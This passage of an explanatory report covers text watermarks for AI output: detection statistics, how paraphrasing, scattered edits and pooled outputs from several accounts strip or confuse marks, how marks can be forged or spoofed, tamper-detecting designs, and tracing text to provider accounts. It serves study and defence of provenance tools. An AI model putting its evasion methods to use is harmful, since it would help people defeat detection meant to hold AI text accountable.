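The fall is so steep because a changed token also spoils the scores of the tokens just after it. If the pattern depends on the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its score only when it and those four are all intact. When edits hit a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of this is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. At the other positions, the detector computes the wrong pattern and the scores are no better than chance.

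The green-list passage from the earlier example had 200 tokens and 30 more green ones than expected by chance, for a z of 4.24. After these edits, only about 7 of the extra 30 remain and z drops to about 1.0, a score that unmarked text reaches about one time in six. If the pattern depends on one preceding token, only two tokens have to be intact, so 56% of the positions survive and z drops only to about 2.4, barely above the 1% threshold. A designer could choose this shorter context, but it makes the pattern easier for a forger to learn.

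This arithmetic can be checked against OpenAI's figures. On the bell curve, a fall in the detection rate from 92% to 66% means that the average score fell to about 73% of its original value, and a fall to 17% means that it fell to about 37%. The calculation predicts 59% and 24% with four preceding tokens, and 81% and 56% with one. The published results lie in between, about where a context of two or three tokens would put them. This comparison is too rough to reveal OpenAI's actual setting, because passages vary and a synonym may take up several tokens, but the simple model gets the size of the effect about right.

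However, people don't edit at random and may rewrite one part of a passage while leaving the rest alone. If 50 consecutive tokens in the middle of the 200-token passage are new, the four tokens after them also lose their scores, leaving 146 intact. The z-score then drops only to about 3.1, compared with 1.0 when the same number of changes is scattered. OpenAI's 17% is for scattered synonyms, so it probably overstates the damage from reworking one paragraph and may understate the damage from rephrasing every sentence.

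Some published results make watermarks look much more robust than this because they measure how often a marked text outscores a human one, whereas a detector compares each text's score with a threshold. *ByteMark* (2026) reports tests of five marks in which 15% of the words were deleted at random or random tokens amounting to 15% of the length were inserted. For four of the marks, including green lists and SynthID-Text, a marked text still outscored a human one in more than 95% of random pairings. But if editing lowered the average z from 8 to 3.5, a marked text would still outscore an unmarked one about 99% of the time, while a detector with a threshold of 4 would report fewer than a third of the marked texts. *ByteMark* also warns that good separation after editing does not imply a high detection rate at the threshold set on clean text.

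Length can make up for editing, at a price. If 24% of the positions survive, it takes about 18 times as much text to get the original score back, which for the 200-token passage means more than 3,500 tokens edited at the same rate. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, asked how far this can go as texts get very long. In their model, a text has n tokens, a share n^(−p) of the positions keeps the mark, and the chance that the next token is not the likeliest one is n^(−q). Detection of Aaronson's scheme is possible when

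2p + q < 1

and detection of textGrain, in its basic form, only when

2p + 2q < 1

When the model has plenty of choice, q is zero and the two conditions are the same, but textGrain does worse when most words are nearly forced. In a 10,000-token text where the most likely token always has a 90% chance, q is a quarter, and the smallest detectable share of surviving positions is around 10% for textGrain and 3% for Aaronson's scheme. These numbers leave out constant factors and mean little by themselves, but theory does predict a gap. The gap may not matter much for ordinary prose. When Meta substituted words at random, textGrain kept as many detections as TextSeal2, which builds on Aaronson's scheme.

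### What a result means

If OpenAI's detector finds its mark in the psychology passage, a careful reader could report that result and add that the setting used flags about one in 100 unmarked passages. If the detector finds no mark, the reader could report that and add that it misses about one in five marked passages of this length, even when nobody has edited them.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, a positive result is 80 times as likely for an unedited marked passage as for an unmarked one, while a negative result is only about five times as likely for the unmarked one. For the 400-token passages with a quarter of their words replaced, these ratios fall to 17 and 1.2. A positive result on an edited text is therefore still fairly strong evidence that it was marked, but a negative result on a text that someone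 may have edited is almost no evidence that it was unmarked. The probability that a text with a positive result is marked also depends on how common marked text is.

A positive result supports the conclusion that an OpenAI model produced many of these words in this order. As with Claude's mark, the ideas and even the first draft may be someone else's. Anthropic says this can happen with proofreading, translation, summaries and converted files. 樊 reports Li's explanation that the mark concerns only the relation between the words and the key, regardless of which sentences make the argument.

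The size of the score doesn't show how much the model contributed. A z of 2.4 could come from a passage that the model wrote in full and the author then edited word by word, or from one in which the author wrote 44% and pasted in the rest. According to 樊, OpenAI says that its mark can't show how much of a text is human work and doesn't settle copyright, legal responsibility or whether the text is true.

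Testing parts of a document separately can show where the mark is. If a 200-token marked paragraph with a z of 4.24 sits in a human essay of 1,000 tokens, the whole essay scores only 1.9, too low to detect at a 1% false positive rate. Sander and colleagues instead test overlapping windows of several lengths. With lengths of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, this essay would need about 80 tests, so the false positive rate for each test must be 80 times lower to keep the overall rate at 1%. That raises the required z to about 3.7, which the marked paragraph would still exceed in a window that fits it. A teacher could then ask the student about that paragraph, though the test can't show whether the student drafted it before using a model.

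A negative result can have many causes besides a human author, another provider or an unmarked model, and the detector doesn't distinguish between them. The passage may be too short, or someone may have edited it, translated it or mixed it with other writing. It may come from ChatGPT used outside the EU, or from a business that uses OpenAI's models through the API and hasn't switched the mark on. It may also come from a Claude model that wrote it before Anthropic added the mark to that model.

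### Rewriting, and why a better watermark won't prevent it

Having another model reword a text takes less effort than replacing words by hand, and it damages the watermark far more. Sander and colleagues found that it removed almost every watermark they tested. *VOW* (2026) compared several schemes after rewording by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and none remained reliably detectable. Longer passages didn't help, and for one scheme the detection rate fell towards zero as the detector read more of the text. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text's mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it, and neither of the two green-list marks in the same test survived in any text.

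The same paper cites an earlier test with milder results, in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. More of the watermark presumably survives when the second model rewords less freely, since any run of words it copies unchanged still counts towards the score.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no watermark design can be strong. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Their result applies when an attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request, and can make small random changes that often keep the answer good and that, over many repetitions, can lead to any other good answer. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge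 of how the watermark works.

Changing a text enough can remove its watermark because every usable detector needs a low false positive rate. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the original request. The detector can flag hardly any of those answers, because if it flagged many, it would also flag good answers that people had written themselves.

Both assumptions are realistic for the psychology passage, because many freely available models can tell a decent 150-word answer from a bad one and can reword it. The assumption about judging quality is less safe for a long legal contract or a piece of original research, where one altered phrase can introduce an error that a weaker model would overlook. Tests and proof checkers can judge programs and formal proofs, though such texts carry little of the watermark in the first place.

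The second assumption can fail when a request has only a handful of acceptable answers, but the watermark is weak in that case anyway because the model had little choice of words. A more interesting gap is that the theorem guarantees only another good answer to the request, which need not make the same points as the first. That is enough for a student who needs any passable essay, but someone who wants to keep a particular argument has far fewer acceptable texts to choose from, and a watermark that depended on meaning could survive in all of them.

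Some researchers are trying to build watermarks based on meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) presents one that did better than the alternatives tested after text was translated into German and French. It generally withstood synonym substitution better than word deletion, and it weakened as the share of edited words rose. Li names marks based on meaning as one of two promising directions but warns that the technical problems are considerable. Such marks could take more rewriting to remove, but the theorem still applies to them when the user is happy with different content.

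Someone with a capable second model could have used it to write the text in the first place, so the theorem matters most when the watermarked model is clearly better than any unwatermarked one. Rewording a good answer is easier than producing one, and as long as that holds, a determined user can have a weaker model reword the better model's text to remove the watermark.

The theorem doesn't apply to people who don't try to remove the watermark. Li expects textGrain to be useful mainly against text that people copy from the model and pass on unchanged, and the detection rates for unedited prose support that view. But it will also flag people who aren't cheating. Someone who openly used ChatGPT to translate their own work has no reason to remove the watermark, and will still be detected after more determined users have removed theirs.

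### Compared with classifiers

Classifiers have much lower claimed error rates. In *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher explains how the company Pangram makes its training data. It starts with texts known to be by people and has a language model write a new text on the topic of each one. The model also edits parts of the human originals so that the classifier can learn to recognise mixed writing. Pangram claims that it wrongly labels 0.0041% of human texts as AI, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts. If those rates held for the psychology passage, both of Pangram's error rates would be far lower than those of OpenAI's watermark.

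The classifier's error rates are the company's own figures and may well be higher in practice, since Puccetti's review found that classifiers generally do worse outside the test set. A watermark detector's false positives come mostly from the chance behaviour of a secret key, which is unrelated to how anyone writes, so a person whose essay is wrongly flagged is hardly more likely to have the next one flagged. A classifier relies on style, so it may repeatedly flag a person whose natural style it mistakes for a machine's, and an average false-positive rate of one in 24,000 would not reveal that.

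Classifiers also don't distinguish help from authorship. Ronacher observes that people who use a model as a writing assistant will often see Pangram label their posts 100% AI, even though they don't feel that the posts are. A post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, prompted Ronacher's article. Pangram labelled the post entirely AI-generated, and Sacks replied that such detectors are bogus. A watermark would have been better evidence that a particular company's model had produced the wording, but Sacks could still have said that the thoughts and the first draft were his own.

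Rewriting makes both watermark detection and classifiers less reliable. When a second model rewrites a watermarked passage, it destroys the link between the words and the key, but the result is still machine-written, so a classifier may still detect it. This advantage is uncertain in practice, because Puccetti's review found that classifiers are poor at recognising paraphrased text.

Li also suggests combining the two kinds of evidence. Because the watermark key is unrelated to writing style, chance errors by the watermark detector and the classifier should be nearly independent, so both would very rarely flag a text that a person wrote unaided. If both flag a passage, that is strong evidence that a model was involved, but the passage could still be a person's draft that a model thoroughly reworked. If only the classifier flags the psychology passage, it may come from an unmarked model, it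 may be paraphrased ChatGPT output, or its author may simply write like a model.

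## Attributing a text to a provider

A journalist who wants to report on the psychology passage has to say whose model produced it, but OpenAI's detector can identify only text from OpenAI's models. In the test that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse, words chosen independently of OpenAI's key score no better than chance. A passage by Claude therefore scores no better than one by a person, even if it carries a strong Anthropic watermark.

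Two companies can use the same watermarking method without their detectors flagging each other's text. Google and Anthropic both use tournament sampling, but each company generates the tournament bits with its own key. If someone scored a Gemini answer with Anthropic's key, about half the bits would be 1, as in unmarked text.

When more than one provider's model has worked on a passage, a watermark match points to the model that chose most of the words in the final version. If ChatGPT writes the passage and Claude then corrects only the commas, the result will probably still match OpenAI's key and not Anthropic's. If Claude rewords every sentence, the result will probably match Anthropic's key, even though the content came from ChatGPT.

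A match identifies the model's developer, which may not be the business that gave the reader the text. Anthropic also marks text from supported models that customers use through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a clinic answers patients with a chatbot built on Claude, the mark in a bad answer identifies Anthropic but not the clinic, which wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose to publish its answers.

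### Testing several providers' keys

The journalist could submit the passage to every provider's detector in turn. With ten independent detectors at a 1% false positive rate, as in the earlier example, an unmarked passage's exact chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. Of 1,000 passages that people wrote themselves, about 91 would match exactly one provider and about 4 would match several. A single match is also what a genuine result would look like, so nothing about these 91 would seem odd.

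The journalist could also attribute marked text to the wrong company. If the passage came from ChatGPT, there would be an 8.6% chance that at least one of the nine other detectors would falsely match it. OpenAI's detector misses about one in five passages of this length, so for about 1.7% of such ChatGPT passages, the journalist would find matches only to the wrong companies.

To correct for this, the journalist has to divide the acceptable error rate among the tests, running each of the ten detectors at 0.1% to keep the overall rate at 1%. The exact figure for fully independent tests is 0.1005%, but dividing by ten keeps the overall rate within 1% even if the detectors tend to err on the same passages, as they might with repetitive text. At this stricter setting, OpenAI's detector would find only about 53% of marked 200-token passages, as estimated earlier.

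A provider may also have more than one key. Phan and colleagues point out that a provider that replaces its key must keep testing for the old ones, because text marked with them stays in circulation. If ten providers have five keys each, the journalist is running 50 tests. Without a correction, an unmarked passage would have a nearly 40% chance of a false match. With a correction, the required z is 3.54, and OpenAI's detector would find only about 36% of marked 200-token passages. Phan and colleagues want each provider to report one false positive rate covering all its active keys. The journalist would then need to correct only for the number of providers.

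In practice, the journalist may be unable to make the correction. OpenAI's detector, as Rijo describes it, gives no score, and a "yes" at the 1% setting doesn't show whether the answer would still be "yes" at 0.1%. The journalist would therefore need a score or a stricter setting from each provider. A shared verifier could make the correction for everyone.

No correction is necessary if the journalist already had a reason to suspect OpenAI and uses only its detector. The mistake is to try ten detectors and report the one that matched as if it were the only one used.

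### When a small edit reverses the meaning

Even a correct match does not show that the model wrote the passage as it now reads. Suppose the passage said that a treatment was safe for teenagers, and someone replaced "safe" with "harmful". In the green-list example, 130 of the 200 tokens were green and z was 4.24. If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, replacing one token affects at most five scored positions, which on average account for only 0.75 of the 30 extra green tokens. The edit therefore lowers the expected green count to 129.25 and z to about 4.14.

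Even if all five tokens had changed from green to red, z would be 3.54, a score that about one in 5,000 unmarked texts would reach. Ten scattered replacements would leave z at about 3.2 on average.

The detector can't catch the edit by looking for a slightly low score, because the edit moved the score by only about a tenth of a unit, while the scores of genuine marked passages of this length vary by about one unit by chance. Puccetti attributes the conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery to human edits making a text more human-like. A simpler explanation, suggested by the arithmetic, is that the detector counts positions, and a word that reverses the meaning of a passage takes up no more of them than any other word.

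*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes piggyback spoofing, in which someone changes a few words of a marked text, or inserts hate speech into it, while the mark remains detectable. According to the paper, even reversing the text's meaning often fails to break marks based on meaning, because the models that convert text into a numerical representation of its meaning tend to miss a large shift that comes from a small edit.

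In 2025, An and colleagues proposed fixing this by training that representation to react to changes of meaning and ignore harmless rewording. According to *DualGuard* (2025), the altered passage then counts as unmarked. This clears the provider of the false statement about teenagers, but it also hides that the provider's model wrote the other 199 tokens.

### Forged marks, blame and denial

A forger can also try to produce marked text without starting from a genuine passage. Puccetti cites a 2024 study by Jovanović and colleagues, which showed that outsiders could learn enough of a watermark's pattern from a model's answers to make new text pass as marked. The same knowledge made the mark easier to remove. Puccetti thinks outsiders can learn watermarks partially, and only with considerable expertise.

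A longer context makes the pattern harder to learn. Puccetti describes a stronger defence, a scheme by Christ and colleagues in which nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked answers from unmarked ones, whatever they ask the model. A forger should then have no visible pattern to study, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who alters a genuine answer.

Forgery undermines accountability in two ways. A provider can be blamed for text that its model never generated, which Puccetti warns could expose it to legal consequences. And once people know that forgery is possible, a provider whose model did generate something harmful can claim that somebody forged or altered it, since the watermark match is the same in either case.

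The credibility of such a denial depends on who would gain from a forgery. Hardly anyone would bother to forge an anonymous psychology passage, but forgery is a much more plausible explanation for a passage that could cause a scandal about the provider.

The secret key makes these disputes harder to settle. The detector uses the same key that the software used to place the mark, so anyone who can run the full test can also produce text that passes it. An auditor would therefore have to trust OpenAI's own test results unless OpenAI shared its key, which would let the auditor forge ChatGPT's mark. Publicly checkable marks are an attempt to let outsiders run the test without also being able to forge the mark.

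### A second signal that breaks

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* presents Cocktail, a design that puts two signals into every token. The robust signal survives edits and shows where the text came from. Edits destroy the fragile signal, so its absence shows that somebody changed the text.

Both signals use Google's tournament sampling, with 30 rounds for each token. The robust signal's rounds take their bits from one key and a single preceding token, so changing a token spoils at most two positions. The fragile signal's rounds use a separate key and everything the model has written so far in the answer, so changing one word spoils every later position. The software standardises capital letters, spacing and invisible characters before calculating any bits, so changes to these don't count as tampering.

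The detector calculates a z-score for each signal and returns one of three results:

- **Intact:** both scores are above their thresholds.
- **Tampered:** the robust score is above its threshold, but the fragile score is not.
- **No-Watermark:** the robust score is not above its threshold, whatever the fragile score.

In one example, a model wrote a cheerful piece of about 200 words on tiki bars in Miami. Nine word substitutions changed "best swimsuit" to "worst swimsuit", "happy" to "unhappy", and the bars' revival to a decline. The robust score fell only slightly, from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78, and the detector classified the text as "Tampered".

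The researchers tested Cocktail on two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The models continued news articles from the C4 dataset and answered questions from LFQA, a set of questions that need long answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 500 texts with each watermark. They then had another model reverse the sentiment of watermarked texts by changing a limited share of the words. In a separate test, they replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random.

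The table gives the results for Llama on the news articles. The first three columns of figures show how many marked texts the detector attributed to the model, at a 1% false positive rate. The last two show how many altered texts the detector recognised as altered, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of intact ones. "1:1" and "4:1" are the ratios of robust to fragile rounds.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | Translated to French and back | Sentiment reversed | Tokens replaced |
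|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 86.0% | 76.4% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 100.0% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| SIR (based on meaning) | 99.0% | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cocktail 1:1 | 99.9% | 82.0% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail 4:1 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

Across both models and both datasets, Cocktail recognised between 89.5% and 100% of the altered texts, while no single-signal mark recognised more than 23.1%. Giving more rounds to the robust signal improved attribution after paraphrasing but made tampering somewhat harder to detect, because the two signals share the limited room for varying the model's word choices. Cocktail's text was about as predictable to a larger language model as text with the other marks, so the second signal did not obviously reduce quality.

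The fragile signal needs a long context. The detector recognised only 7% of the altered texts when the signal depended on the last 40 characters, or roughly nine tokens, but 88% when it depended on the last 200 characters. A mark whose pattern depends on four preceding tokens, as Raschka reports for Claude's, would therefore be of little use for detecting tampering.

The attribution figures for paraphrased text are much better than those from the tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, and probably overstate the robustness of every watermark in the table. The texts came from small models with a lot of freedom in word choice. The paraphrasing tool dates from 2023, and the version of SynthID-Text tested used only one preceding token. The evidence that Cocktail can expose small edits is stronger than the evidence that its robust signal would survive rewording by a current model.

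Quotation is a more basic difficulty because the fragile signal depends on everything from the first word of the answer. It breaks if someone accurately copies only the second paragraph or adds their own sentence at the top, and the detector would then return Tampered for words nobody had changed. If the signal depended on only the preceding 200 characters, it would recover after the first few lines of the excerpt, but more altered texts would pass undetected.

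Changes near the end of a text are hard for Cocktail to detect. If someone altered a word at the start of the last tenth of the tiki-bar piece, the fragile score would drop only from 9.63 to about 8.7, which is within ordinary variation. The last sentence of a psychology passage may well be its conclusion, where a reversal would do the most harm. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests scoring the final part of the text separately, but doesn't test that.

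They also argue that a forger who learned the robust pattern would still fail to reproduce the fragile one, so the detector would label the forgery Tampered. This is plausible but untested, and it would make the label ambiguous. A Tampered result could come from a malicious edit, a corrected typing error, a fair quotation or a forgery, and in the last case the model wrote none of the text. Intact is the more useful result for accountability, because a provider would find it much harder to claim that a forger had imitated both signals. Even so, in the worst of these tests, about one altered text in ten was not labelled Tampered.

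### Signed records and provider logs

A digital signature can show with near certainty that a text hasn't been altered, and an earlier scheme called Bileve tried to embed one in the text's wording. In Cocktail's evaluation, the signature failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts. A detector has to split the text back into tokens, and these don't always match the tokens the model produced. The signature also covered only the first 44 tokens. Bileve's text had about six times the perplexity (a standard measure of how improbable a text is) of Cocktail's.

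Signatures work far better when they are attached to a file. If the psychology passage had come in a document with a content credential, changing "safe" to "harmful", even in the last sentence, would have made the check fail. Anyone can run the check without a secret key, and Anthropic offers a free tool for the credentials it issues. Puccetti recommends signed metadata for sensitive material such as AI-generated medical documents. That seems right as long as the document stays in its original file.

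Most text never had a credential, so a missing one on a web page is not evidence of tampering. Cocktail has the advantage of putting its fragile signal in the words, so the signal is copied with them. Someone who strips the credential and then edits the text will usually still break that signal, although the signal is weaker evidence than a signature.

Only a provider's log can show what the original passage said, and comparing the two texts would show that "safe" had become "harmful". A log search also works for short or predictable answers that carry hardly any watermark. Puccetti rates logs as slightly more resistant to editing than watermarks. The two methods also work well together, since the journalist can use a watermark match to identify which company to ask for a log search.

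How far to trust the search depends on what the provider would gain from the result. If OpenAI finds an embarrassing answer in its log and hands it over, that is strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote it. If OpenAI reports that it found nothing, that is weaker evidence that ChatGPT didn't write it, because the user may have had the conversation deleted, the search may have been too strict, or OpenAI may be protecting itself. An Intact result would be most valuable in this kind of dispute, but only if someone other than OpenAI could run the detector.

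## Tracing a text to an account

Knowing which company's model wrote a text often doesn't help the people it harmed. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a bot that uses ChatGPT to run romance scams. The victims won't think to check its messages for a watermark. A messaging platform could detect the mark and ban the bot, but the scammer would move to another platform. If the mark revealed which account the bot was using, OpenAI could cut off its access to the model, and the police might be able to find the scammer.

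An ordinary watermark can't reveal which account generated a text, because the provider marks every user's text with the same key. To trace accounts, the provider can give each one its own key or use a multi-bit watermark to write an account number into the text.

### A separate key for each account

If each account has its own key, an investigator tests the scammer's messages against every key. False positives accumulate across these tests, as they do across the ten providers' detectors, but on a much larger scale. If a provider has a billion accounts and each test has a 1% false positive rate, a text marked with none of the keys will match about 10 million of them.

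To keep the overall false match rate at 1%, the rate for each key has to be a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to a z of about 6.7. In the earlier example, 65% of the tokens in a marked passage were green, so the expected score for T tokens is

z = 0.3 √T

The expected z-score reaches 6.7, the threshold for testing a billion keys, at about 500 tokens. Testing a single key at a 1% false-positive rate requires a z-score of only 2.33, which the expected score reaches at about 60 tokens. Because scores vary around the average, the detector would still miss half of the marked passages at these lengths. To find 90% of them, it would need about 700 tokens for a billion keys and 140 for one.

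The 200-token psychology passage is therefore too short to trace to an account. Its z of 4.24 was strong evidence when there was one key to test, but among a billion keys, more than 10,000 would score at least as high by chance.

The required length grows by about 50 tokens for each tenfold increase in the number of accounts. If the investigator has already used bank records to narrow the search to 1,000 accounts, about 200 tokens are enough for the expected score to reach the threshold. Phan and colleagues want a single false positive rate for all of a provider's active keys, and that rate would have to cover every account.

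Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Testing 500 tokens against a billion keys takes 500 billion calculations. At ten million a second, one processor would need about 14 hours, which is acceptable for a serious fraud case but too slow for a spam filter. Cohen and colleagues rejected separate keys as too slow for widespread detection when ChatGPT reportedly had 180 million monthly users. Unless the provider also adds a shared key, it must run the whole search even to find out whether ChatGPT wrote the text.

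### Writing an account number into the text

Thirty bits can distinguish about 1.07 billion accounts. To write them into a text, the software usually has each token carry one bit. The key and the preceding tokens determine which bit the next token carries. The software favours green tokens if that bit is 1 and red tokens if it is 0. The detector groups the tokens by the bit they carry and recovers each bit by majority vote.

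In a 200-token passage, each bit gets about seven votes. If 65% of the votes are right, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and the chance that all 30 majorities are right is about one in 800. Recovering all 30 bits 90% of the time would take about 2,200 tokens, three times as many as with separate keys.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark in which every token carries some evidence about every bit of the account number. The software divides the vocabulary into green and red once for each bit, then favours the tokens that agree with the most bits. As the text grows, it counts how many tokens have agreed or disagreed with each bit, and gives more weight to bits with more disagreement than agreement. In tests with 16, 32 and 64 bits, this method recovered messages more accurately than eight earlier schemes in most practical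 settings.

However, better coding can't overcome a weak signal. If each token gives one green-or-red vote that is right 65% of the time, each token can carry at most about 0.066 bits. Recovering 30 bits therefore takes at least 455 tokens, whatever the coding method. A system that needs far fewer tokens must be getting more information from each one.

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) encodes an account number in the text without changing the model's probabilities on average over keys. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "overcast" and a 40% chance of being "grey". The software divides a line from 0 to 1, giving "overcast" the part up to 0.6 and "grey" the rest. The key and the preceding tokens determine a point on the line, say 0.5. If the next bit of the account number is 0, the software moves the point forward by 0.25, to 0.75, and writes "grey". If the bit is 1, it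 moves the point forward by 0.75, wrapping around to 0.25, and writes "overcast".

The original point is equally likely to be anywhere, so the moved point is too, and "overcast" still comes up 60% of the time. The detector recomputes the point, checks which word followed and adds up the evidence for each bit. One token can carry up to three bits when the model has many likely words to choose from, and the software skips tokens that allow almost no choice. The detector also needs the probabilities, so it has to run a language model, though a smaller one from the same family is enough.

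In tests on 200-token texts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PURA recovered the whole message 95.8% of the time for 30-bit messages and 91.7% for 36-bit messages. It used a three-billion-parameter model to check the texts. The texts were continuations of web text generated at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of choice for each next word. Answers with more predictable wording would carry fewer bits.

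*ARGH-Mark*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, gets similar results with a much larger bonus. It adds 5 to the favoured tokens' logits, which multiplies their weight by 148, compared with 7.4 for the bonus of 2 in the earlier green-list example. When a word with a 99.9% chance isn't on the favoured list, the model could then pick a worse one about one time in eight. ARGH-Mark also repeats a short fixed pattern through the text, with a bonus of 15, so that the detector can find its place again after someone adds or deletes words.

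ARGH-Mark recovered its 32-bit messages from 99.9% of 384-token texts, presumably all of them, since each test used only 100 texts. At 200 tokens, the rate was 96% for continued web text and 90% for news summaries. Li and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible, but this is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that a related scheme with a bonus of only 3 raised perplexity from 5.0 to 8.3, while PURA left it unchanged.

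### What happens after editing

Both systems can use about 150 words of unedited text to recover a number long enough to identify one account among a billion. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Editing the text lowers recovery rates, just as it lowers detection rates for ordinary watermarks.

| System | Bits | Tokens | Editing | Whole message recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
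| PURA | 30 | 200 | None | 95.8% |
| PURA | 36 | 200 | None | 91.7% |
| ARGH-Mark | 32 | 384 | None | 99.9% |
| ARGH-Mark | 32 | 200 | None | 90–96% |
| WeaveMark | 32 | 200 | None | 89.8% |
| WeaveMark | 16 | 200 | 10% of tokens replaced | 86.0% |
| PURA, no error repair | 18 | 200 | 10% of tokens replaced | 84.8% |
| PURA, no error repair | 18 | 200 | Paraphrased | 37.8% |
| PURA, no error repair | 18 | 200 | Rewritten to remove marks | 9–23% |

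The edited texts in the table carried 16 or 18 bits, and 18 bits can distinguish only 262,144 accounts. A 30-bit number would presumably be harder to recover, because more bits would have to be worked out from the same surviving evidence. PURA's full version can repair some errors with extra check bits, but Guo and colleagues switched these off for this test. ARGH-Mark can correct one wrong bit in each block, but Li and colleagues tested it on text with added, deleted and replaced tokens, not on paraphrased text.

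Some papers report the share of bits recovered, which looks far better than the share of whole messages recovered. PURA recovered more than 85% of bits correctly under every general kind of editing tested, even with 36-bit messages. At 85%, more than five of the 36 bits are wrong on average, so the decoded number belongs to another account or to none. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90% "extraction accuracy" for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. If that figure counts bits, about three in each message are wrong.

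A wrong bit is dangerous because the result still looks like an account number. If a billion accounts each have a 30-bit number, 93% of the possible numbers are taken, so an error will nearly always point to an innocent customer. The detector also produces a number from human-written text. Longer numbers help because most can stay unused. With 37 bits, a billion accounts take up only 0.7% of the possible numbers, so a random result will seldom match a real customer.

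Gloaguen and colleagues criticise most earlier tests for giving detectors only marked texts and measuring how much of the message came back, because most texts that an investigator might check have no mark. They instead calculate how confident the detector can be in each bit, and report only the bits that pass a statistical test. If 20 of 30 bits pass, the other 10 leave about 1,000 possible accounts. Guo and colleagues likewise say that short or heavily rewritten texts can be used for "candidate narrowing" rather than for recovering the exact number.

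More text can make up for some of the damage from rewriting. Under the most effective rewriting method Guo and colleagues tried, the share of correct bits rose from 78% at 200 tokens to 98% at 5,000. A scam bot that chats with its victims for weeks will produce that much text, but an anonymous post or a threatening letter is rarely that long.

### Users who pool their outputs

People can also cause the detector to return the wrong account number by combining text from several accounts. If the owners of accounts 0011 and 0101 mix their outputs, the first and last bits still come out as 0 and 1, but the votes on the middle bits conflict. The detector might return 0111, which could be a third person's number.

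Film studios face a similar problem when they send reviewers advance copies. A studio can make two versions of each scene and give every reviewer a different combination. But reviewers who work together can mix scenes from their copies to hide where a leak came from. Mathematicians have designed sets of combinations, called fingerprinting codes, that still let the studio identify at least one of the group, as long as the group isn't larger than the code allows for. No code can guarantee that the studio will identify all of them, because the group can always leak one person's copy unaltered.

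Cohen and colleagues use such a code as the account number. They create two secret keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and mark each user's text with the keys that match the user's code. If users don't pool their outputs, 30 bits are enough for about a billion accounts, and the detector tests 60 keys instead of one per account. They prove that the method identifies at least one member of a group that pools its outputs and doesn't accuse anyone outside it, except with negligible probability. The proof also covers a user who asks the model many questions and assembles a text from the answers, which earlier guarantees didn't cover.

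The guarantee requires a lot of text. Cohen and colleagues divide the model's output into blocks, each with enough choice of words to be detected on its own. Even without pooling, the number of blocks that must survive editing grows with the number of bits times a security setting. For 30 bits and a setting of 40, that is around 1,200 blocks, which is closer to the length of a book than a message, though the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the size of the group more than quadruples the requirement. To trace a group, the detector must also check every user again.

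The design can detect that the provider's model wrote a short passage as reliably as the original watermark can, but it needs more text to identify the account. It can also trace pooled outputs when one person controls all the accounts. For example, if a scammer opens five accounts and mixes their outputs, the code can expose one of the five.

### What providers do now, and what their logs can reveal

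Anthropic says that neither its mark nor its key contains information about users, their organisations or their chats. According to Rijo, OpenAI says only that its detector doesn't identify users, which doesn't specify what information the mark could carry.

Users have to take these statements largely on trust. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell PURA's text from unmarked text, it was right 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance. If a provider began to add account numbers with a method like this, readers wouldn't notice. An auditor with several accounts might detect the change by giving each account the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. The mix of answers should be the same for every account under one shared key, but would differ between accounts if each had its own number embedded.

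A provider's log can link a text to an account even if the watermark doesn't identify the account. Anthropic already lets eligible law enforcement bodies and regulators use its detector, so police who find a match in a scammer's messages could ask Anthropic to search its logs. The search may turn up an email address or payment details.

Even if the provider still has the conversation, an outsider needs the provider's voluntary help or a legal demand it must obey. The requirements for such a demand differ between countries. A search for a short standard answer may return hundreds of accounts that received the same words.

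The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests guidance on letting search engines index the output records of free AI models. Anyone could then search for a matching text without asking the provider. The index could omit account names, but people mention their names, illnesses and employers in conversations, so publishing the records could expose far more people than it helped trace.

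An account number in the text has one privacy advantage over a log, because the provider needs to store only a list of numbers and accounts, not what anyone wrote. But after a user deletes a chat and the provider erases its copy, every published copy of the text still carries the number, even though a log search would find nothing. The two methods can also be combined, since a partly recovered number would let the provider search the conversations of 1,000 accounts instead of everyone's.

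### Investigation and anonymity

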